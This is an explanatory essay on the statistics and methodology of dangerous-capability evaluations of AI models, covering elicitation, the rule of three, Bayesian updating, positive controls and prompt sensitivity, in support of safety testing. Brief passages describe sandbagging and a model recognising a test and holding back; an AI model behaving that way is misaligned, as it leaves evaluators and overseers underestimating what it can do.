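# Why it is hard to prove that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

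## What does it mean to say that a model lacks a capability?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies and some governments run these tests on new models. They very often hope the model will fail, because a model that can't do the dangerous thing needs no special protection against people who want to use it for that purpose. But a model can fail a test for many reasons besides lacking the capability.

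Most of the models at issue are large language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks the next token, adds it to the list and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete. An AI agent is a model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it act. The scaffold gives the model tools such as a command line or a web browser, some memory, and a loop in which it takes a step, reads the result and takes another.

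*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, divides an evaluation into four steps. First, the developer picks a measure of risk, such as the number of security holes a model might slip into the company's code each month. Second, it builds a proxy task, which is a safe or cheap stand-in for the real task. Third, it tries to get the best performance it can from the model on the proxy task, a step called elicitation. Finally, it extrapolates from that performance to the risk.

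The answer matters to both companies and governments. Several companies have published capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards, and a negative test result lets a company treat a model as below the threshold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, rely on the "inability argument" that a model which shows no dangerous capability in testing probably can't cause harm with it. Governments don't want to be surprised by what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats underestimating a model as one of the main things to avoid. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities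 from a conference with participants from 11 countries, says that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

### Capability, propensity and performance

A model's capability is what it can do under some feasible way of using it, whether or not it does so by default. Its propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances, and its performance is what it did in a particular test. A chatbot that declines every request for malicious code has a low propensity to write it, but its refusals are little evidence of whether it could.

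*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) explains the difference between capability and performance with the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin will make mistakes if the room is badly lit or he is distracted, but he still has the ability. A language model's performance likewise depends on conditions that the tester has to choose, such as the wording of the prompt, the rule for picking tokens, the tools, and the filters on inputs and outputs. The tester can't avoid making some of these choices, because the model on its own only produces scores for possible next tokens. Every test result therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, but people quote it as though it described the model alone.

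### One success against every possible failure

On what Harding and Sharadin take to be the working definition among machine-learning researchers, a model M can do X if there is some set of background conditions B under which it does X reliably. In symbols:

can(M, X) ⇔ there exists a B such that M reliably does X under B

Now negate it:

cannot(M, X) ⇔ for every B, M does not reliably do X under B

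An evaluator can show that a model has a capability by finding one set-up that works. Showing that the model lacks it would require covering every prompt, tool and computing budget, as well as every form of further training if someone might get hold of the model's parameters. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation was as good as it could be.

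One success doesn't always show that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With enough luck, it could output a correct answer to any question, but nobody would say that it can do arithmetic. Or suppose a user tells a chatbot to output 57 whatever he asks, then asks for 23 + 34. The chatbot gives the correct answer without adding the numbers. A model can also pass a test because it memorised the answers in training. Showing that a model has a capability therefore requires success that is repeatable and isn't a coincidence, but this is still much easier than showing that it lacks the capability.

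How repeatable a model's success must be to count as a capability depends on the harm. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, success in a single situation may be enough to worry about. For example, a model that writes a working attack program once in a thousand tries is close to useless for someone who must check each try by hand, but good enough for someone with a script that checks them automatically.

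### Who, with what, and how often

Nobody can test every possible way of using a model, so evidence can't establish a claim as broad as "This model cannot help with cyberattacks." A more sensible claim is narrower, such as "A lone amateur with ordinary paid access, a month of effort and publicly available tools can't get this model to break into a typical company network more than one time in a hundred." That claim may be false, but evidence could support it because it specifies an actor, the actor's resources and a success rate.

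The actor matters because people differ a great deal in how much they can get out of the same model. According to the AI Security Institute, they differ in technical skill at elicitation, in whether they know the subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in whether they have the money for more expensive methods, such as running several copies of a model together. The institute says research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing used for training. A result that holds for an amateur with little money might therefore not hold for a well-funded team.

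Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testers must be better at finding dangerous uses than the attackers they have in mind. Testers have some advantages, because a company can give them a helpful-only model (one trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests) or let them fine-tune the model (train it further) on the dangerous task itself. These advantages last only as long as outsiders can't do the same. If the company publishes the model's parameters, or someone steals them, attackers can do roughly what the testers can. A claim that a model lacks a capability can therefore depend on how well its parameters are protected.

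Redwood Research describes human-bounding elicitation, which sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, building tools around it or fine-tuning it. The limit depends on how the testers' labour and skill compare with the adversary's. In Redwood's example, a developer pays a red team of 100 full-time contractors to attack its own system. The team probably outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and has more skill per person, so if it fails, the terrorists probably would too. Its failure gives no such assurance about the entire open-source community, which might come up with much better methods next year, so Redwood recommends repeating the tests as methods improve.

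Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the possibility that inputs in real use will trigger dangerous behaviour that no test input did, even without a human adversary trying to bring it out. The extreme case is a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests. Comparing the red team with terrorists doesn't help with this problem. The developer has to construct a stand-in that behaves at least as dangerously as the real model might, and argue that it does.

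Researchers disagree about whether evaluations can establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces such a bound for particular models in a particular deployment, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question. Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can establish upper bounds under current methods. The two positions are closer than they look, because Barnett and Thiergart allow that testers who are better than attackers at eliciting a model's abilities could in principle assess human misuse of an existing model. They don't accept a similar assurance for an AI system acting on its own, which might be much better at using its abilities than testers are at drawing them out. This seems right to me only as a claim about current methods, which is how they state it.

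### What counts as a failure

Suppose a tester makes 100 requests. The model refuses 95 of them, attempts the other five and gets four right. Its success rate is 4% if refusals count as failures and 80% if they are excluded.

On Harding and Sharadin's account, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it tried. Trying, in this sense, requires no will or intention. A model counts as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They propose a behavioural test for this: the output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant details do. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, then replacing 23 with 24 should alter the answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The chatbot instructed to output 57 fails the test because it will also output 57 for 24 + 34.

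Their evaluation procedure follows from this. The evaluator puts many questions to the model under several set-ups, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and measures how often the rest succeed. If the model succeeds reliably under any set-up, it has the capability. In the example, the evaluator would therefore exclude the refusals and use the 80% success rate, though five attempts are weak evidence. Harding and Sharadin also warn against drawing conclusions about a model that attempts only a narrow range of questions.

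The account has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. If training were so effective that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. The paper suggests also requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. It counts a fine-tuned model as a new model, but grants that if a little fine-tuning brings out a skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it. This distinction is awkward for dangerous capabilities, because someone who steals the parameters can fine-tune them whether or not the result counts as the same model. It therefore makes more sense to count cheap further training among the feasible ways of using the original.

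The account also leaves the asymmetry where it was. An evaluator can try several set-ups, and the definition ranges over all of them.

### When a failure is evidence

Negative results are still useful, because absence of evidence is sometimes evidence of absence. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely we were to find the thing if it were there. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no car has excellent evidence that there is no car, but if he glances in and sees no needle, he has learned almost nothing, because he would probably have missed one anyway.

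Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write C for "the model has the capability" and F for "it failed the test". Then:

odds of C after F = odds of C before × P(F given C) / P(F given not C)

A model without the capability will nearly always fail, so the denominator is about 1 and the fraction is roughly P(F given C), the chance that the test misses a capability the model has. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks the model is 50% likely to have the capability. If the test would catch the capability 90% of the time, a failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If the test would catch it only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to about 44%.

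A long run of failures can put a statistical upper limit on a model's success rate, but only for the set-up tested. If the prompt was bad, repeating the test with it doesn't show how the model would perform with a better one.

### Thinking step by step

People can wrongly conclude that a model lacks a capability even when nobody is hiding anything. Arithmetic is a harmless example. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, was poor at it. In July of that year, some early users noticed that the model could do sums it normally got wrong if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem in stages. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) gave the technique its usual name and showed that a few worked examples in the prompt raised scores on reasoning problems.

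The examples then turned out to be unnecessary. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 that was already available to OpenAI's customers. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and used a second prompt to extract the answer. Without any change to the model, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

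More attempts with the plain prompt would not have revealed any of this, because Kojima and colleagues had the model always pick its highest-scoring token, so it would have scored 17.7% every time. The model could also do better than 78.7%. With eight worked examples, it reached 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. Later that year, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) described an automated prompt search that found a wordier version of the step-by-step sentence, which scored 82.0% and 43.0% on the same benchmarks with no examples. The step-by-step sentence didn't improve results on common-sense questions and did little for smaller models, which may really have lacked the ability. But an evaluator who had used only the plain prompt and written down "cannot do multi-step arithmetic" would have mistaken a limit that came mostly from the prompt for a limit of the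 model.

A test for a dangerous capability can go wrong in the same way, and in others:

- The evaluators made too few attempts.
- The prompt suited the model badly.
- The model ran out of its token budget (the text it may read and write on one attempt), lacked a tool it needed, or gave a good answer that the scoring rejected.
- The model refused, or held back on purpose.
- The test task was a poor stand-in for the real one.
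- The test came too early, before further training or better tools.

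## How much does a run of failed attempts prove?

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 30 attempts at writing a working attack program, and all 30 fail. The model may be unable to write the program with this prompt and these tools, or it may succeed occasionally and have failed all 30 times by chance. A simple calculation shows how high its success rate could be before 30 failures in a row become implausible.

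Let p be the model's success rate, which is the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent of each other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives is the solution to:

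(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 30 attempts fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below 9.5%. The 95% confidence means that evaluators who always calculate the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time.

For small p, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and for 30 attempts it gives 10%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated the lesson for surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had ever died in their series of operations. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) describe the rule as an approximation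 to the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard exact bound for success rates.

An upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate isn't very reassuring. A model with a 1% success rate has a 74% chance of failing all 30 of an evaluator's attempts, but an attacker who makes 200 attempts and checks each output with a script has an 87% chance of getting at least one success.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of failures an evaluator needs to push the bound below a chosen rate:

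n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If every attempt is equally likely to succeed, it takes 59 failed attempts in a row to rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Engineers use the same calculation to decide how many tests equipment must pass without a failure. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that estimates whether shoppers are old enough to buy restricted goods, but only as a rule of thumb, because the software isn't equally likely to fail on every face. Hacking tasks also differ in difficulty. If a model fails 299 different tasks, the 1% limit applies to its average success rate on tasks of that sort, and it could still usually succeed on some type of task the evaluator didn't sample.

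The 9.5% figure applies only to the prompt, scaffold and token budget tested, so it isn't an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can't provide such a bound.

### From a success rate to a belief

The bound also doesn't measure how likely the model is to have the capability, which takes Bayes' rule again to calculate. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is 30% likely to have a capability. The test detects the capability in 60% of the models that have it and never flags a model that doesn't. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability, and the test would detect it in 180 of them and miss it in 120. The 700 incapable models would all fail. Of the 820 models that fail, 120, or about 15%, would be capable. If the test instead detected 95% of capable models, only 15 of them would fail, making up about 2% of the 715 failures.

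The starting probability is a matter of judgement, and using a supposedly neutral one to avoid that judgement works poorly when nobody has seen a success. Tuyl and colleagues show that only two of the common neutral choices agree with the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should instead put what they already know into the calculation. It also warns that using the 95% bound as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. For instance, a developer that multiplied 9.5% by the number of attacks it expected would be treating the edge of the plausible range as its best guess.

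A fixed detection rate of 60% is also a simplification, since tests usually catch very capable models more easily than slightly capable ones. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) therefore treats a test's sensitivity as varying with how dangerous the model is. The highest level of danger that testers find is then a lower bound on the real level. One can then calculate how likely testers are to miss a model that has crossed a threshold, and how much further AI will have advanced by the time they notice.

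### More attempts with the same method

A model that has a capability can still fail a test for it because of sampling error (bad luck in a limited number of attempts) or elicitation error (a method that doesn't bring the capability out). More attempts reduce only the sampling error.

Take the evaluator who starts at 30%, and suppose that her prompt works on only 60% of capable models. Those models succeed on 5% of attempts. The other 40% never succeed with that prompt, although they would with a better one. Her probability that the model is capable then falls as follows:

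- After 10 failures, it is 25%.
- After 100 failures, it is 15%.
- After 1,000 failures, it is still 15%.

She learned almost nothing from the last 900 attempts. If she had instead used them to try a second prompt that works on half of the capable models the first one misses, the figure would have fallen to about 8%. After 1,000 attempts, the rule of three would have given her an upper bound of 0.3% on the first prompt's success rate, which is strong evidence only about that prompt.

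How much a failure proves depends on what share of capable models the prompt will miss, and in practice nobody knows that share.

### Testing the test

One way to find out is to run the test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint (Kaur, July 2026), builds this into a general formula. The paper mostly concerns harmful outputs, such as a chatbot answering a request it should have refused, but the formula also works for capabilities.

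Let q1 be the chance that one run of a test elicits the behaviour from a dangerous model, and q0 the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. If n independent runs all come up empty, the evaluator should multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by the likelihood ratio:

[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

In the example with 60% detection, q1 was 0.6, q0 was 0 and n was 1, so the ratio was 0.4.

A failed attack is more informative the more its success rate against dangerous models differs from its success rate against acceptable ones. Kaur imagines a campaign by expert attackers that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If dangerous models gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable models to one in 2,000, about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list would all have to fail to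 do the same. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failures in a row would be weaker evidence than one was in the first case. If it succeeded equally often against both kinds, its failure would be no evidence either way. Kaur concludes that an attack's success rate, which testers usually report, is the wrong measure of how much its failure proves.

For many dangerous capabilities, q0 is close to zero, so most of the uncertainty is about q1. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but that almost none report how often their tests catch these models.

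A positive control also leaves some uncertainty. Suppose a test detects the capability in all ten models known to have it. The 95% upper bound on the test's miss rate is then 26%, so it might still miss a quarter of capable models. If a new model had a 30% chance of having the capability before the test, it could still have about a 10% chance after failing it.

The control also has to resemble the model under test. Kaur notes that if the control is an older model that tries its best on every task, and the model under test is a newer one that recognises the test and holds back, the measured q1 would be too high and the failure would be weaker evidence than the formula implies. Researchers can plant a hidden capability in a model and see whether a test finds it, but a planted capability may be easier to bring out than a natural one.

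The exponent n is also open to doubt. With q1 at 0.6, five failed runs would lower the evaluator's probability that the model is capable from 30% to 0.4%, but only if each run has an independent chance of catching a capable model. Kaur therefore requires each run to use a different operator or random seed and to carry nothing over from the last one. Even this may not be enough, because five operators who learned the same techniques will tend to miss the same models. If every run misses the same 40% of capable models, five failed runs lower the probability only to 15%, the same as one failed run.

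### How many prompts a clean result needs

Kaur also calculates how large a test must be for a clean result, meaning one with no harmful outputs, to be worth something. The calculation compares a model that gives harmful answers at some rate with a safer model whose rate is half that. This table gives the number of independent prompts needed:

| What the clean result would do | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
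|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds twofold towards the safer model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Happen less than 5% of the time if the model had this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A behaviour that is ten times rarer needs a test about ten times larger. Kaur assumes that evaluators can run at most 100,000 prompts. At that limit, if the behaviour occurs less often than about 1.4 times in 100,000, a clean result shifts the odds by less than a factor of two. Kaur suggests that evaluators who suspect a harm is this rare should stop enlarging the test and either look for other kinds of evidence or change what they count. Counting borderline answers, for example, makes the counted events more common, so the test needs fewer prompts.

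These figures are somewhat pessimistic for a capability test, because telling a 1% success rate from a 0.5% rate is harder than telling it from zero. If the alternative is a model that never succeeds, a twofold shift at a rate of 1% takes 69 failures rather than 138. The number of failures needed still grows tenfold with each column.

The size of the shift the evaluator needs depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable, and who regards releasing a dangerous model as 100 times worse than delaying an acceptable one. The regulator should approve the release only after a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 prompts at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%.

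Kaur then compares eight existing test suites with these requirements. The comparison uses only the number of prompts in each suite, and the harm rates are assumptions. The suites also don't all measure the same thing. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a set of multiple-choice questions. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100. A model that gave harmful answers at a rate of 0.1% would get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time, and on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. None of the eight suites is large enough to bring such a model's chance of a clean result below 5%.

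Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which takes even more prompts. A tester would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the existing suites, the chance of detecting this fall ranges from 15% to 59%.

But the same arithmetic shows that a clean result is strong evidence when the behaviour would be common. Seven of the eight suites are large enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. A clean result on all 520 AdvBench prompts reduces the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate by a factor of almost 14. Kaur objects on these grounds to people who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. The objection seems correct, and it also applies to tests of capabilities. If past experience suggests that a model able to do a task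 would succeed on a third of its attempts, then 30 failures are excellent evidence that the model can't do the task in that set-up, since a model that could would fail all 30 only about five times in a million.

Kaur adds that at a 1% rate, a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong as the evidence from one observed harm. This is true but a little misleading. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful answers in 520, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three. Seeing only one therefore also points towards the safer model, as Kaur acknowledges. Since both results favour the same conclusion, comparing them gives no reason to think that failures can outweigh a success in a capability test.

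### When 500 prompts aren't 500 attempts

All of these sample sizes assume that the attempts are independent. They often aren't. Test designers tend to write a few templates and then produce many variations of each, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse its neighbours. (Rewording a prompt can also change the result a great deal, which is a separate difficulty.)

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If prompts come in families of m, and the correlation between results within a family is ρ, then the effective sample size is:

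n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three would give an upper bound of around 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in formulas meant for independent trials is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the clustering directly.

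The problem is worse when an expert adapts each attempt to the last. Someone who sends a model 100 messages, choosing each one after reading the previous reply, has run one trial of their method, not 100. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the likelihood-ratio formula in their own favour by counting the messages separately.

A result can be ambiguous even when the numbers are exact, as in Anthropic's July 2023 report on its model Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts and found four for which its response was more harmful than a standard refusal, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and counted prompts rather than responses. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were bad. The share of responses that were harmful is more relevant,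 because responses are what users receive. Anthropic didn't publish enough to calculate it. Kaur reviewed nine such disclosures by AI developers and found only one measurement with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact total. None of the nine included how correlated the results were.

### Deciding in advance what would count

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by choosing the success rate that matters before testing begins. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats the question as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a threshold p0 and starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at least that high. She then runs n trials and counts k successes. If a model with a success rate of exactly p0 would succeed k or fewer times in less than 5% of such tests,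 she concludes that the tested model's rate is below p0.

The calculation can allow for some successes. To show that a rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 attempts with no successes, 473 with one, or 628 with two. The calculation also shows when a test was too small to support its conclusion. Thirty attempts can't establish a rate below 1%, because even if all 30 fail, the upper bound is 9.5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply their method to published evaluations and report that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered, meaning they had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

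An underpowered test can also hurt developers. Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold. It still has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts and so failing the test. The evaluator can run more attempts, but she has to plan for them in advance. Suppose she clears a model if it never succeeds in 299 attempts, but when she sees exactly one success, she extends the test to 473 attempts and clears the model if it doesn't succeed again. Her chance of wrongly clearing a model at the 1% threshold then rises from 5% to about 7.6%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes the same problem in robotics, where researchers often have only 10 or 50 trials and extending a fixed-size test can undermine its guarantees.

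A sequential test lets the evaluator check the results after every attempt. She picks an unacceptable success rate and an acceptable one, say 1% and 0.1%. After each attempt she updates the likelihood ratio between them, and she stops once it is far enough in either direction. Each failure moves the ratio slightly towards the lower rate, while each success moves it a long way towards the higher one. If she accepts about a 5% chance of error either way, she can stop after 326 straight failures, and testing a model with a 0.1% success rate takes a little over 400 attempts on average. A test with the same error rates but a fixed number of attempts takes 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. The savings matter most for long tasks, where a single attempt can be expensive.

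Developers also test for many capabilities at once, which makes a mistake more likely. If a model is exactly at the threshold for 20 capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 capabilities and a threshold success rate of 1%, the evaluator needs a run of 597 failures for each capability instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction from Simes's method, which ranks the results and applies looser limits further down the ranking.

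The Bonferroni correction requires a list of capabilities. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study the more general problem of bounding the probability of the most common thing not yet observed. With M possible categories and a permitted error of α, a corrected rule of three gives a bound of ln(M/α)/n after n trials. They prove that when the number of categories is unlimited, a useful bound can't depend on the number of trials alone and must also use the pattern of what was observed. Their intended applications are in ecology and genetics rather than AI, but the result suggests that a claim such as "this model has no dangerous capabilities" is much harder to support than a claim about 20 named ones.

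### From a thousand tests to a billion queries

Even a well-designed test uses far fewer queries than a popular model receives. If a model does something dangerous once in a million queries, a test with 1,000 queries will miss it 99.9% of the time, but a billion queries from users will produce it about 1,000 times.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare behaviors from small tests in which those behaviors never occurred. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will comply with it, rather than only recording whether it did. A model that refuses a request may still have had a small chance of complying, which repeated sampling can reveal.

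The researchers estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If the extreme scores follow a common statistical pattern, which Jones and colleagues argue they often should, these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to have appeared in the test. For example, the researchers can use 1,000 queries to estimate how risky the worst query in 100,000 will be.

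To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only version of one of Anthropic's Claude models write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all aimed at finding out how to make it. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from sets of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

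The forecasts can be far off, though. The average error for the worst query was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, although most forecasts were much closer. Most of the experiments also measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, because this takes little compute, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. Three-quarters of the time, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

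Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is very risky. If 100,000 people each send a query with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, about ten will get one. An evaluator who looked only for prompts that reliably produce one would miss this risk.

This improves on counting successes because it can distinguish a test in which no query had any chance of succeeding from one in which several came close. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Kaur gives some reason to doubt that test queries resemble real ones. Prompts within the AdvBench and HarmBench suites were about three times as similar to each other as to a sample of 9,089 real users' messages. That sample shows ordinary use, however, and Kaur knows of no large public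 collection of messages from real attackers. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 in their experiments, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requires a factor of a million.

The method also works better for some failures than others. A model that can explain how to make a poison but usually refuses will reveal the information at some low rate, which a careful evaluator can measure and extrapolate from. A model that could hack into a company if it had a better scaffold may have a success rate of practically zero on every test query, which leaves the evaluator with no trend to extrapolate.

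## How much does the wording of the prompt change the result?

All of these calculations hold the prompt fixed. This wouldn't matter if every reasonable wording of a request gave nearly the same score. Researchers have spent years measuring how much scores vary with wording, but they still disagree about how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the way they grade its answers.

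Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. A tester might label the options (A) and (B) instead of 1 and 2, add a space, put the worked examples in a different order, or write "select" instead of "choose". Adding "Let's think step by step" doesn't count, because it adds an instruction.

It can be hard to tell whether a rewording keeps the meaning. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used software to swap medical terms for synonyms. One of the paper's examples replaces "fever" with "pyrexia", which means the same thing, but another replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". A model that changes its answer after the second swap may just be responding to the change in meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a stricter method. It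 had one model rewrite 285 prompts and two other models check each rewrite, and kept only the 262 that both checkers accepted.

### Why spacing matters to a model

A person reads "Answer:" and "answer :" as the same thing, but a language model receives two different lists of tokens. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through a series of layers. Each layer outputs new numbers, called a hidden state, and the hidden state from the last layer determines the scores for possible next tokens.

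Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use calculus to explain how a small difference at the start can survive to the end. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the model gives the correct next token y. If the two states are close together, then approximately:

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

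The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the change:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The first factor on the right is how sensitive the model's confidence in the correct answer is to changes in the hidden state. The second is the distance between the two prompts' hidden states. If the layers gave prompts with the same meaning nearly identical hidden states, the second factor would be close to zero and the wording would barely matter.

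Liu and Chu found that an image classifier moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers, while language models moved reworded versions of a prompt further apart. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between the hidden states of reworded prompts grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. When the researchers forced the hidden states of two such prompts to coincide at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording.

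That intervention is better evidence than the inequality, which only limits how large the change could be. The approximation also assumes that the two states are close, and a distance of 70 hardly suggests that they are. The comparison with the image classifier is not quite fair either. Liu and Chu scaled the image features to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They measured raw distances in the language models, and these can grow simply because the vectors get longer. Their 11 language models had at most 4 billion parameters each, far fewer than the models that companies test for dangerous capabilities.

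Liu and Chu also found that, in a model with 4 billion parameters, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by formatting slips such as extra spaces, and then paraphrases. They think this is because typing errors break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. In nine of the 11 models, the choice of template (the fixed text around the question) explained more of the variation in the scores for the next token than the question did.

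### From paraphrases to single characters

Two early projects established that the effect could be large. Sadrieh (2026) recounts them in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method that changes only superficial features such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found gaps of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between formats with the same meaning. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues studied paraphrases instead, using 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances. Changing the paraphrase altered the models' scores and also which model came out ahead. (The 76 points is the largest gap Sclar's team found, not a typical one.)

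Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, made the change about as small as it can be. Tests often show the model a few worked examples before the real question. Su and colleagues kept the examples and the questions the same and varied only the character between one example and the next, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols, including the line break. This table gives some of their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

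| Model | Worst score | Best score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (new line) | 39.8% | 3.7 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) | 43.4% | 6.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (!) | 73.7% | 4.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (?) | 78.6% (@) | 69.3% | 8.8 points |

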